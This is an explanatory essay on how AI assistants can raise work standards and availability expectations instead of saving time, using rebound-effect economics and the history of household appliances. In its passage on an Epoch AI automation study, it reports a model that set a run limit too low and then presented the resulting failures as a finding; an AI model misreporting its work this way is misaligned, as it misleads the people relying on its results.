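# When AI assistants change what users expect of themselves

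## What does it mean for an assistant to change what people expect of themselves?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that drafts text, writes code, looks things up and carries out tasks at a person's request. Many people adopt one to save time, but they may not end up with more of it, because a tool that makes work easier can also change how much work people do and how good they think it has to be. Economists and sociologists debated this pattern in housework decades before AI assistants existed.

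A worker who answers 20 emails a day at 6 minutes each spends 120 minutes on them. If an assistant drafts the replies and the worker needs only 2 minutes to read, correct and send each one, the same 20 emails take 40 minutes, which saves 80 minutes a day.

The worker might keep the 80 minutes and go home earlier. Or the worker might write more replies, since a message that didn't deserve six minutes may deserve two. At two minutes each, 60 replies fit into the old two hours. Economists call the part of a saving that disappears this way a rebound effect. The worker might also go from sending two lines by the end of the day to sending three paragraphs, with the figures attached, within the hour. Colleagues get used to this, and a two-line reply at the end of the day starts to look like slacking. If the longer replies take six minutes each even with the assistant's help, 20 emails take 120 minutes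 again.

| | Replies a day | Minutes per reply | Total minutes | What counts as a good enough reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 20 | 6 | 120 | Two lines, same day |
| The worker keeps the time | 20 | 2 | 40 | Two lines, same day |
| The worker writes more replies | 60 | 2 | 120 | Two lines, same day |
| Longer, faster replies become normal | 20 | 6 | 120 | Three paragraphs, within the hour |

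These are pure cases, and a real worker would probably land on some mixture of them.

### What assistants can take over

Email is a small job by the standards of late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures what AI agents can do by their time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and finds that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

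The time horizon describes how hard a task is for humans, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than they are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are for someone with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work. The exact figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation.

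Results are more mixed for ordinary office work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a human had submitted it. One model running a pilot experiment set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a finding. But Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from the test because one model usually got it right first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. Hong's (2026) follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard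 for an employee.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), the AI developer OpenAI looked at how its own staff use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That is a lot of work to hand over, though more than half of those tasks still needed a person.

So somebody still has to check, which is why the email worker's time per reply falls to two minutes and not to zero. Checking is an ordinary part of *delegation*, which means handing a task, or part of one, to a tool or another agent while keeping responsibility for the result. Delegation also helps define what counts as work. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, borrows a 1934 definition from Reid, who counted an unpaid household activity as production if the household could delegate it to someone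 outside, given the right income, market conditions and "personal inclinations". By this definition, cooking dinner is production and enjoying an evening off is not, because only the cooking can be delegated. A cheap assistant changes the market conditions for many tasks at once, but a given person may or may not be inclined to hand them over.

### What changes when expectations change

A *standard* is the amount, quality or speed of work that a person, or the people around them, consider enough. For the email worker, it was two lines by the end of the day. The definition includes both the person and the people around them because they can disagree. A worker can think two lines are plenty when the rest of the department has come to expect three paragraphs.

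*Availability* is how readily others expect a person to respond, including outside working hours. It can increase even if replies don't get longer or better. When a reply took six minutes to write, it was easy to defend leaving a message from nine in the evening until morning. If the assistant has already put a draft on the person's phone and replying takes two minutes, the same delay can look like a choice to ignore the sender.

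A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants or counts as enough. It differs from doing more of something only because it now takes less effort. Someone who writes 60 replies where they used to write 20 may always have wanted to answer all 60 messages, but 40 of them weren't worth the time until an assistant made replying faster.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the assistant goes offline for a week. A worker who wrote more only because it took less effort goes back to 20 short replies and doesn't feel bad about it. A worker whose preferences have shifted either goes back to short replies and feels behind, or stays late to keep writing three paragraphs by hand. But the second worker might feel behind only because colleagues now expect more. In that case, the department's standard has moved and the worker is reacting sensibly to other people. Separating these cases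 takes evidence about what people want and what others ask of them, not just records of how they spend their time.

None of this makes a higher standard bad. The three paragraphs may save a colleague an afternoon of confusion, and the worker may be proud of them. Whether the standard is good for the worker depends on their *reflective interest*, which is what they would want for themselves if they were informed, calm and able to compare the alternatives. Philosophers spell out this condition in competing ways. Suppose that, on a quiet day, the worker compared a month of old replies with a month of new ones, knowing what else they could have done with those 80 minutes a day. Some people would choose the better replies. Others would be dismayed at a trade they had never deliberately made. A worker who keeps sending long replies on busy days could be in either group.

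### Hours, intensity and standards

When people complain that a tool has them "working more", they could mean that they work longer hours. They could also mean that they fit more into each hour, by doing more tasks, working faster or pausing less. Or they could mean that their work now has to meet a higher standard.

The table shows that hours, intensity and standards can change separately. The worker who writes 60 replies now gets through 30 an hour instead of 10. By that measure intensity has tripled, though no single reply has to be better than before. The worker who writes three paragraphs still answers 10 emails an hour, but to a higher standard. Both spend the same 120 minutes on email as before, so measuring only hours would miss both changes.

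Even the worker who keeps the 80 minutes may not work a shorter day. If the employment contract fixes eight hours, the day looks the same length from the outside however the worker uses the saved time. The worker may do other tasks, which makes the day more intense, or take what economists call on-the-job leisure, meaning time at work not spent working.

A standard can also rise while hours fall. If the worker settles on somewhat fuller replies that take four minutes each, the 20 emails take 80 minutes. The replies are better than they used to be, and the worker still saves 40 minutes. The further the standard rises, the less time the worker saves.

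### How researchers measure time

To find out how people use their time, a survey might ask, "How much time do you usually spend on housework in a week?" Researchers call the answers recall estimates, and they are not very accurate. Ramey reports studies in which people's estimates for their weekly activities added up to between 187 and 250 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

That is an overshoot of roughly 11% to 49%. If the email worker exaggerated by the same proportions, they would report a true 120 minutes as about 134 to 179 minutes. At the upper end the error is nearly an hour, not far short of the 80-minute saving a researcher would be trying to detect. People surely don't exaggerate every activity by the same proportion, so the researcher also wouldn't know which activities they had inflated.

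A time diary avoids much of this. Participants record what they do over a whole day, typically in intervals of five to fifteen minutes. Because the day has a fixed length, an extra half hour of email leaves half an hour less for something else. Studies that check different methods against each other have found diaries to be the most accurate source for time spent on housework, so Ramey gives them more weight than recall or anecdote.

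Diaries have problems too, because someone has to decide how to classify each activity. Early studies of housework differed on whether to count gardening and playing with children, and Ramey cautions that subtle differences in classification could change her estimates by a couple of hours a week. AI will create many similar cases. For example, ten minutes spent explaining to an assistant what a reply should contain could count as email, computer use or management.

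The bigger limitation for this subject is that a diary records only time and activity. The email worker's diary would show two hours of email both before the assistant was introduced and after the standard rose. To learn that the standard had risen, a researcher would need to read the emails, time the responses or ask the worker and the colleagues what they now consider acceptable.

### The fifteen-hour week

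The hope that better tools will give people their time back is much older than computers. Its best-known statement is the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and he imagined three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He worried more about what ordinary people would do with the free time than about whether it would arrive.

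Keynes did see how rising expectations might get in the way. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours' situation, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above other people. He thought people could satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and would then turn their energies elsewhere. Relative needs might be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Wanting to answer email promptly enough to be useful is closer to an absolute need, while wanting to answer faster than everyone else in the department is a relative one, which an assistant used by the whole department can't satisfy for everybody.

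By 2015, most of Keynes's forecast could be checked for the United States. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found that output per person was right on track for the eightfold increase Keynes predicted. The average full-time workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 by 1970, but then it stopped falling. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980. Friedman notes that a more productive society can consume more without working more, work less without consuming less, or do some of both. Americans did some of both for well over a century and then, on average, stopped taking any of the gain as shorter weeks.

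Friedman thinks habit and social influences on consumption helped stop the workweek from shrinking further in the 1970s, but that inequality was the main cause. Slow-moving social conventions, for instance, can't easily explain the timing, because they had already changed enough to let the workweek fall by some 30 hours and had no obvious reason to stop changing then. The median family's real income, however, grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only 0.3% a year after that, so most families never received the gains that Keynes expected them to spend on leisure. Their continued long hours therefore don't prove that their wants simply grew. Similarly, we can't conclude that the email worker preferred better replies to 80 free minutes without knowing whether the employer ever offered the 80 minutes.

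## Why can a time-saving tool leave people with no more time?

Economists first worked out an answer by studying coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons expected better steam engines to make Britain burn more coal. British engines already got far more work out of each ton than they had a century earlier, and many people hoped that further improvements would make the country's coal last longer, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas."

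His main example was the blast furnace. When a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the better design saves. Efficiency can also make a new use possible. Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The same thing can happen with time. Someone who never wrote up their meetings because each write-up took an hour may start once it takes five minutes, and the tool then adds five minutes of work per meeting without saving any time.

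Jevons saw the same pattern in labour. A new machine puts people out of work for a while, but it makes the product cheaper, and the extra demand can create more work than the machine took away. He thought sewing machines had often raised seamstresses' wages for this reason. His argument that coal consumption would rise was about industries, where a lower price brings in more customers. He left out household coal, which was about a third of the total, and thought families could certainly burn less of it if they put up with less comfort. A freelance translator who works twice as fast with an AI tool and charges less is in a similar position to those industries, and could end up working longer hours. The same may not be true of an employee with a fixed number of messages to answer.

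### From energy to time

The argument returned in the energy debates after the 1973 oil embargo. *Jevons Paradox*, by Polimeni, Mayumi and colleagues, cites papers by the economists Brookes (1979) and Khazzoom (1980) for the view that better efficiency can raise a whole economy's energy use. Saunders named the idea after them in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth* (1992) and examined it using the standard theory of economic growth. The results depended on how easily producers could use energy in place of labour, capital and materials, according to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology.

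Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, expresses the rebound effect as a formula:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

where the expected saving is what people would save if they did exactly as much as before. If a better boiler should save 100 units of gas and saves only 60, the rebound is 40%. At 100% the saving has disappeared. Above 100% people use more than they did before the improvement, which economists call backfire.

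For single household services, measured rebounds are often large but below 100%. Chitnis, Fouquet and Sorrell (2020), in *Rebound effects for household energy services in the UK*, estimated direct rebounds of 70% for heating and 54% for car travel. Whole economies are harder to study because researchers must also track what people buy with the money they save on fuel. Stern found estimates ranging from backfire, where energy use rises, to larger savings than expected. A couple of recent studies put the economy-wide rebound at around 100%, but he thinks this still needs confirming.

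In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, Becker (1965) had already provided a way to apply this reasoning to time. Becker treated a household as a small factory that combines goods with its members' own time. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, so its full cost is the ticket price plus the value of what the person could have done instead. Saving time therefore lowers the full cost of an activity, even if no money changes hands, and people tend to do more of an activity when its cost falls.

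Binswanger (2001), in *Technological progress and sustainable development*, pointed out that there should be a rebound in time as well as in energy. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, formalized the idea. People with faster transport may travel farther instead of arriving earlier, and people with washing machines may wash their clothes more often. The effect could be large, because time is often the biggest cost of an activity. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite figures for US car travel in which people's time costs more than six times as much as the fuel. But they had too little good data on time use to measure the rebound.

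Some later work uses similar terms for a different effect. Sorrell, Gatersleben and Druckman (2020), in *The limits of energy sufficiency*, write about "time-use rebounds", and Mizobuchi and Yamagami (2018) find a "time rebound effect" among Japanese households with dishwashers and clothes dryers. Both terms refer to the extra energy people use in the hours they have saved, whereas the email worker's rebound is extra time spent.

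### Working out the email example

Let *t* be the number of minutes a reply takes. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the number of replies responds to *t*. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% cut in the time per reply leads the worker to write about 0.5% more replies. Finally, let *A* stand for the worker's standard, meaning how much email work they want to do at any given cost in time. If *e* is the same at every level of *t*, the number of replies is

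replies = A · t^(−e)

and multiplying by *t* gives the total time:

total time = A · t^(1−e)

If *e* is below 1, the worker's total time on email falls when replies get faster. If *e* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and *t* drops out, so the worker spends the same time on email however fast the assistant is. If *e* is above 1, faster replies mean more time on email.

For the email worker, *t* falls from 6 minutes to 2, which multiplies the original 20 replies by 3^e. When *e* is 0.5, the worker writes about 35 replies in 69 minutes. The worker expected to save 80 minutes but saves 50.7, so the rebound is 1 − 50.7/80, or 37%.

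| Elasticity *e* | Replies a day | Total minutes | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 69 | 37% |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 104 | 208 | 210% (backfire) |

For a very small improvement, the rebound equals the elasticity, *e*, which energy researchers commonly use as their measure of rebound. This approximation is inaccurate for a change as big as this one, where an elasticity of 0.5 gives a rebound of 37%, not 50%.

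A real worker's *e* probably wouldn't stay constant either. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to shrink quickly once a home is warmer than about 22°C, because few people want it much hotter. They also note that rebounds tend to be larger in poorer households, which are further from having all the heat they want. Similarly, someone with hundreds of unanswered messages could have a larger rebound than someone who already answers everything.

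Estimating *e* from real data is difficult because people choose their own tools. People who write a lot of email have the most reason to get an assistant, so users might write more than non-users even if the assistant changed nothing. Energy researchers have the same problem with drivers who buy efficient cars because they expect to drive long distances. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell describe a model of car travel by Small and Van Dender in which a standard method that ignores this problem overestimated the short-run rebound by 88%. Other factors may have contributed to the overestimate.

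Whether a tool saves time also depends on whose time we count. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand* (2026), followed ten UK households before, during and after a trial of robot vacuum cleaners. During the trial, the total time spent cleaning floors, including the robot's time, rose by 189%, while the residents' manual cleaning time fell by 45%. The trial looks like backfire if we include the robot's hours, but like a large saving if we count only the residents'. Ten households is a very small sample, but the distinction also applies to AI agents, which can run for hours while the user does something else. The time the user spends instructing the agent and checking its work still belongs in *t*, as does the time a robot's owner spends setting it up and clearing the floor.

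The saved minutes can also go to other work. Suppose the worker sticks to 20 replies, saves 80 minutes on email and spends 50 of them writing reports. There is no rebound in email, but across all work the worker has kept only 30 of the expected 80 minutes, a rebound of about 63%.

### Telling a lower cost from a higher standard

So far *A* has stayed the same, so the worker has sent every extra reply because each reply takes less time. Now suppose a time diary shows the worker spending 104 minutes a day on email, which is 52 replies at 2 minutes each.

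This could be a strong response to the shorter time per reply, with *e* at about 0.87 and *A* unchanged, or a weaker response combined with a preference shift. With *e* at 0.5, the shorter time per reply alone would lead to 35 replies in 69 minutes. If *A* also rises by half, the worker writes 52 replies in 104 minutes. Both explanations predict the same total time and number of replies, so neither a diary nor a count of sent messages can tell them apart.

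In principle, taking the assistant offline, as in the earlier thought experiment, can do so. Replies then take 6 minutes again, so any difference from the old routine must come from *A*.

| | Before the assistant | With the assistant | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to cost only (*e* = 0.87, *A* unchanged) | 20 replies, 120 minutes | 52 replies, 104 minutes | 20 replies, 120 minutes |
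| Higher standard (*e* = 0.5, *A* up by half) | 20 replies, 120 minutes | 52 replies, 104 minutes | 30 replies, 180 minutes |

A worker whose standard has risen now wants to spend an hour a day more on email than before they ever had the assistant.

The same method works for better replies if we measure the work in old-style two-line replies. The worker who sends 20 three-paragraph replies spends 6 minutes on each, as long as three short replies take with the assistant, so the total is equivalent to 60 short replies. If the time saved per reply played no part in this increase, *e* is 0 and *A* has tripled. Without the assistant, each long reply would take 18 minutes and the full set would take six hours. A worker who had written 60 short replies only because the assistant made them quick would go back to 20 without it and finish in two hours.

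In practice the test is harder to interpret. The worker might keep writing 30 replies a day for the first week out of habit. A longer withdrawal would give the habit time to fade, but over several months the standard itself might drift back down. A short outage can also mislead in the other direction, because the worker may put off the extra replies until the assistant comes back.

The worker may also have lost some skill. Suppose that after a year with the assistant, writing a reply by hand takes 9 minutes instead of 6. With *e* at 0.5 and *A* unchanged, the worker would write about 16 replies and spend 147 minutes on them. Someone who looked only at the total time would conclude the standard had risen, even though the worker is writing fewer replies than at the start. So the test has to measure the minutes per reply as well as the total.

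Other people's expectations are harder to deal with, because colleagues who still have their assistants may keep expecting 30 replies. Withdrawing the assistant from the whole department would remove some of that pressure, but clients would still have their own expectations.

People may also react differently when a price rises than when it falls. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell report that energy demand tends to respond more strongly when prices are rising. The main reason seems to be that people who insulate their homes when fuel is expensive don't remove the insulation when fuel gets cheap again. Changes in office work could persist in a similar way. Someone who promised clients a weekly update when each one took two minutes with an AI assistant still owes them that update after the assistant is gone.

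Lastly, the formula describes what the worker wants to do, but the worker may not have 180 minutes a day for email. The worker would then write 20 replies and feel an hour behind, and someone counting messages could not tell that the standard had changed.

### When a rebound is a gain

A rebound can be good for the person who gets the better tool, even though it is a failure for a policy meant to cut energy use. The worker with an elasticity of 1 writes 60 replies and saves no time, but could have stopped at 20 and kept the 80 minutes. If they freely chose to write 40 more, each must have been worth at least the 2 minutes it took.

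Most of the extra replies were worth more than the 2 minutes each took. The worker only just decided against the 21st reply when replies took 6 minutes, so it was worth nearly 6 minutes to them. The 60th was worth only 2. Together, the 40 extra replies are worth about 52 minutes more than the time they took. The worker also saves 80 minutes on the original 20 replies, for a total gain of about 132 minutes (120 × ln 3, the area beside the demand curve between 2 and 6 minutes). By their own reckoning, the worker with a 100% rebound is better off than if they had kept to 20 replies and gone home early.

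Economists call this kind of gain consumer surplus. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that owners of efficient equipment get more of it because they use the equipment more. *Will Technological Change Save the World?* makes a similar point about countries, which can use the wider options that better technology gives them however they think will improve their welfare.

The calculation assumes that the worker chose to send the extra replies and that what they wanted didn't change. If a manager demanded 60 replies, the worker would still spend 120 minutes on email and might gain nothing. If the worker's own standard has risen, whether they gained depends on whether we value the replies by what they wanted before or what they want now. The calculation also leaves out the recipients, who now have 40 more messages a day to read.

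### Why theory can't predict the direction

Economists split a person's response to a task becoming quicker into two parts. The substitution effect is that the worker writes more replies because each one now takes less time relative to other tasks. The income effect is the worker's use of the time gained. They can do everything they did before and have 80 minutes left over, which they may spend on more replies, on other work or at home.

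Becker used these two effects to study how long people work for pay, and showed that the result depends on which hours become more productive. If a tool makes paid work more productive and hourly pay rises as a result, an hour off costs more in lost earnings, which encourages people to work longer. But they are also richer and can afford more time off.

Tools that save time outside work, such as Becker's examples of supermarkets, telephones and electric razors, have the opposite effects from tools that save time in paid work. Time-consuming activities take less time, which draws people towards them and away from paid work. But people who can fit more into their free time also want more goods to use in it, and they have to earn the money to buy them. An assistant that plans holidays could therefore affect paid hours differently from one that drafts reports. In both cases, the outcome depends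 on which effect is stronger. An employee on a fixed salary doesn't fit the paid-work case neatly, because writing more reports doesn't directly raise their pay.

Ramey reaches a similar result for household appliances. In her model, a household divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure, and combines appliances with its own time to produce things like meals and clean clothes. The effect of cheaper appliances depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the household can use machines in place of time. When this elasticity is above 1, cheaper appliances raise the ratio of paid work hours to housework hours. When it is 1, the ratio doesn't change, and when it is below 1, the ratio falls.

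For example, suppose laundry is a household's only housework. The household spends 8 hours a week on it, values its time at $10 an hour and pays $20 a week for machines, so laundry costs it $100 a week in time and money. With the preferences Ramey assumes, the household keeps spending $100 worth of resources on laundry when machines get cheaper. Now halve the price of machines:

| Elasticity of substitution | Weekly laundry time |
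|---|---|
| 2 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 | 8 hours |
| 0.5 | 8 hours 30 minutes |

In the last case, the household can't easily replace its own time with machines. Clean clothes have become cheaper, so the household wants more of them, and washing more clothes takes more of its time.

The household in this model takes none of the gain as leisure because its preferences give leisure a fixed share of the day. Any time it saves on laundry goes into paid work. This result follows from the model's simple mathematical form and isn't evidence about how real families behave. Ramey describes a model with different assumptions, by Jones, Manuelli and McGrattan, in which better home technology raises paid hours only if the things people buy and the things they make at home are complements, meaning that having more of one makes them want more of the other.

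Cowan argued that appliances made housework less tiring but no shorter. The economic historian Mokyr later coined the term "Cowan Paradox" for the apparent failure of housework to decline as appliances spread. Ramey replies that there is no paradox, because standard theory allows time spent on housework to rise, fall or stay the same when appliances improve. Finding out which happened requires consistent measurements of how people spent their time over many decades.

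## Did household appliances reduce housework?

Much of the early American evidence comes from farms. The Purnell Act of 1925 paid for studies in which more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, kept round-the-clock diaries for seven days. *Time Spent in Housework*, by the sociologist Vanek (Scientific American, 1974), compared these diaries with a national survey from 1965. Women with paid jobs did less housework than women had 50 years earlier, but women without paid jobs did just as much.

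This was surprising, because most American homes had acquired electricity, running water and a washing machine between the two sets of diaries. Family size couldn't explain it, since the housewives in both periods had a little under two children on average.

Ramey shows that the mix of tasks changed. Housewives in the 1960s spent less time on food and clothes than those in the 1920s, but more on caring for other people and much more on shopping, travel and running the household. Apart from two small outliers, the averages in the farm and town studies from the 1920s to the 1950s were all between 47 and 56.5 hours a week. At least five of the original research teams also noticed that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them.

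### Cowan's washing machine

The historian Cowan gave an explanation in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983) and retold it for general readers in "Less Work For Mother", an article in *Invention & Technology*. Laundry is her clearest example.

Before the electric washer, someone had to fill the tub by hand, scrub the clothes, put each piece through a wringer, hang it up and empty the tub. Ironing often took a second day. Many families paid to avoid this work. Some hired a laundress, including a few very poor households where the mother was disabled or worked full time. Others used commercial steam laundries, which had reached almost every urban neighbourhood by the 1920s.

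Buying an electric washer looked cheaper than paying a laundress every week, because the housewife's labor was unpaid. Families that had sent their laundry out began washing it at home again, and the housewife took over work that a laundress had been paid to do.

In families that had always done their own washing, the washing machine cut the work per item, but the number of items grew. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing and ironing. Housewives began changing both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding a fresh one. Teenagers went from changing their underwear weekly to changing it daily. In the 1960s, no-iron fabrics led families to wash clothes at home that they used to send to the dry cleaner.

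The average time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964. Cowan adds that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. These figures cover different years, but if we combine them, the time per pound of laundry fell by about 90% and the rebound was slightly more than 100%, meaning that the extra laundry took up all the time saved and a little more.

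Higher standards don't explain all of this. Moving the wash from the laundress to the housewife gave the housewife more work without making anyone's clothes cleaner. Only the extra sheets and underwear clearly reflect a higher standard of cleanliness.

The same thing happened with cleaning floors. The number of domestic servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920 while the number of households grew, so the country went from about one servant for every 11 households to one for every 17. In comfortable homes, the housewife now vacuumed the rugs that a maid used to sweep. Poorer families, who had never had a maid, tended to get a vacuum cleaner along with a bigger home and more carpet, and they went from beating the rugs twice a year to vacuuming them every week or even every day.

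Ramey estimates that servants did eight hours of work a week per household in 1900 and one hour by 1950. Appliances may therefore have saved a good deal of time while only making up for the loss of servants. Two women interviewed in the 1920s said, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

Cowan also counts the car as a household appliance, and in this case the extra work came from other people. Grocers, bakers and doctors used to come to the door, but businesses found they could stop delivering once housewives could drive. One expert estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

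The machines were still useful. According to Cowan, a housewife in 1950 could achieve on her own the middle-class standard of health and cleanliness that had taken a staff of three or four in 1850.

### The 42-hour mistake

Some economists disputed that the hours had stayed the same. Lebergott argued that housewives' work had fallen by around 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and many others repeated his figures. Ramey later re-examined the sources Lebergott had used.

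One of Lebergott's two sources was a 1917 dissertation by Leeds on 60 families in Pennsylvania. The housewives in it estimated that they did 56 hours of housework a week. A table on the previous page also included hired help and other family members, who did another 46 hours between them, for a total of 102. Lebergott used this table as if it described the housewife alone. His other source was the activist Charlotte Gilman, who had never carried out a study. Her figure of 12 hours a day was an assumption in a hypothetical example.

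To replace these numbers, Ramey used a 1920s diary study by Wilson to estimate how housework varied between families. A woman with no children and at least some high school education did about 44 hours a week. Each child aged six or over added almost two hours. A youngest child aged between one and five added nearly seven hours, and a baby under one added 17. Women who had never attended high school did about six hours more than those who had. Electricity and plumbing made no detectable difference. Ramey then applied these results to census figures on families and education for each decade from 1900 to 1960, and used national diary surveys from 1965 onwards. For other groups, she combined whatever studies she could find.

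| Change in weekly hours of housework | 1900–1965 | 1965–2005 | 1900–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | −6 | −12 | −18 |
| Men aged 18–64 | +7 | +6 | +13 |

Women's average housework fell from 47 hours a week in 1900 to 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. Across the whole population, including children and older people, the average rose slightly, from 16.4 hours to 18.5. Children do only about four hours of housework a week, and the share of the population under 18 fell from 40% to 25%, so the average could rise without anyone doing more.

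Ramey's method assumes that before 1965 only family circumstances and education affected housewives' hours, so her estimates for those years couldn't have shown an effect of appliances even if there was one. Two accurate predictions support the assumption. Her equation based on data from the 1920s gives a figure for 1960 very close to what the national survey found in 1965. In the other direction, an equation based on the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for the women in Wilson's study, who actually did 52.7. If appliances had cut housewives' total hours by much between the two periods, both predictions should have been inaccurate.

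There is less evidence on men. Ramey had only a few early studies, in which employed husbands did two to six hours of housework a week. For the years before 1920, she had to assume that men did no more than they did in the 1920s.

### What happened after 1965?

Half of the 18-hour fall in women's housework came between 1965 and 1975. Electricity, running water and appliances, which were supposed to have caused the fall, had mostly spread between 1900 and 1950, at least 15 years before the largest drop in hours.

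Ramey found that housework fell by seven hours a week among married women without jobs, after allowing for family circumstances and education. Laundry and care of clothes accounted for three of those hours, cooking and washing up for two, shopping and household management for 1.6, and cleaning for only half an hour. Based on this pattern, Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than washing machines and vacuum cleaners. She also mentions the birth control pill and the women's movement, and leaves the question open.

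Polyester and other no-iron fabrics made the family wash bigger, as Cowan says, but they also eliminated a lot of ironing. Her laundry figures stop in 1964, just before the time spent on clothes dropped. Her claim that housewives still worked 50 to 60 hours a week in 1980 also conflicts with Ramey's estimates, which show their work week falling by about eight hours by 1975 and then hardly changing. Cowan and Ramey therefore broadly agree about the period up to the mid-1960s, but not about the years after it. Rising standards used up the time saved for decades, but evidently didn't do so indefinitely.

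Others think the hours were already falling much earlier. For *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) went back to many of the original Purnell Act diaries, found in the US National Archives. The diaries included names and addresses, so Gershuny and Harms could find more than 93% of the women in the census and learn about their households. Rural women's core housework (cooking and cleaning) fell continuously over 85 years. Time spent on childcare and shopping grew, but not by enough to cancel the fall.

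Gershuny and Harms consider Vanek's claim refuted. They divided the change in housework into a part due to different family circumstances and jobs, and a part due to women in similar circumstances behaving differently. Most of the change came from different behaviour, which they attributed partly to labour-saving technology. But in this kind of calculation, "behaviour" includes everything the measured circumstances don't explain, so the effect of washing machines can't be separated from that of ready meals or changing attitudes.

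Researchers disagree partly about what to count as housework. They all find that time spent cooking fell and time spent shopping rose. If a woman saves an hour on the dishes and spends it driving a child to hockey practice, her core housework falls by an hour but her total housework stays the same. Similarly, the email worker who uses the time saved on email to write reports does not work less overall.

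### Did appliances free women for paid work?

The share of American married women in the workforce rose from about 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980. Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) argued that appliances were "engines of liberation" that made this rise possible by cutting the time women needed to spend at home. On this view, women used the saved time for paid work rather than for keeping a cleaner house.

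Ramey's model allows appliances to either increase or reduce housework. In the national figures, she found little evidence that cheap appliances moved people out of housework and into jobs. If they had, paid hours should have risen relative to housework as appliances became cheaper compared with wages, but she found almost no relationship. From 1900 to 1960, while appliances were spreading, paid hours fell relative to housework. This is not a very strong test, because it uses the whole population's hours, and men's shorter working weeks could have hidden a shift among women.

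Cowan objected more bluntly that most women took jobs because they needed the money. By her figures, employed wives still did about 35 hours of housework a week on top of their jobs. She thought appliances helped mainly by making this double day physically bearable. She also credited medicine, a less obvious kind of household technology. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles could need a month of care and a child with pneumonia six months of bed rest, and the mother usually provided that care.

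American married women did less housework as appliances spread, but they also did more paid work, which would have left them less time for housework with or without a dishwasher. The Institute for Social Research's *The kids are all right* reports that between 1983 and 2015 their paid work rose from 19.1 to 28.2 hours a week while their housework fell from 26.9 to 15.4.

To test whether appliances change how women spend their time, researchers need differences in ownership that don't depend on the women's own plans. *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) describes several attempts. Coen-Pirani and colleagues used the share of single women in each US state who owned an appliance to predict whether married women there owned one, and then looked at whether those married women had jobs. Munro got similar results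 with data from Brazil, but he also got them when he replaced the washing machine with a television. A television doesn't reduce housework, so the method was probably picking up other differences between places. A study by Tewari and Wang gives more support to the theory that appliances free women for paid work. It found that a Chinese rebate programme led more households to buy durable goods, reduced housework and brought more women into paid work.

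### What families learned about dirt

Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother*, thinks standards of cleanliness and nutrition rose for reasons that had little to do with machines, such as families learning that dirt could kill them.

In Mokyr's model, a household values health, goods and leisure. It decides how much to clean based on how much it thinks cleaning improves health. That belief depends on the best science of the day and on how much of it the household has heard and accepted. When the science improves, or the household accepts more of it, the household expects an hour of scrubbing to improve its health more than before. It then scrubs more and rests less, even if its tools haven't changed.

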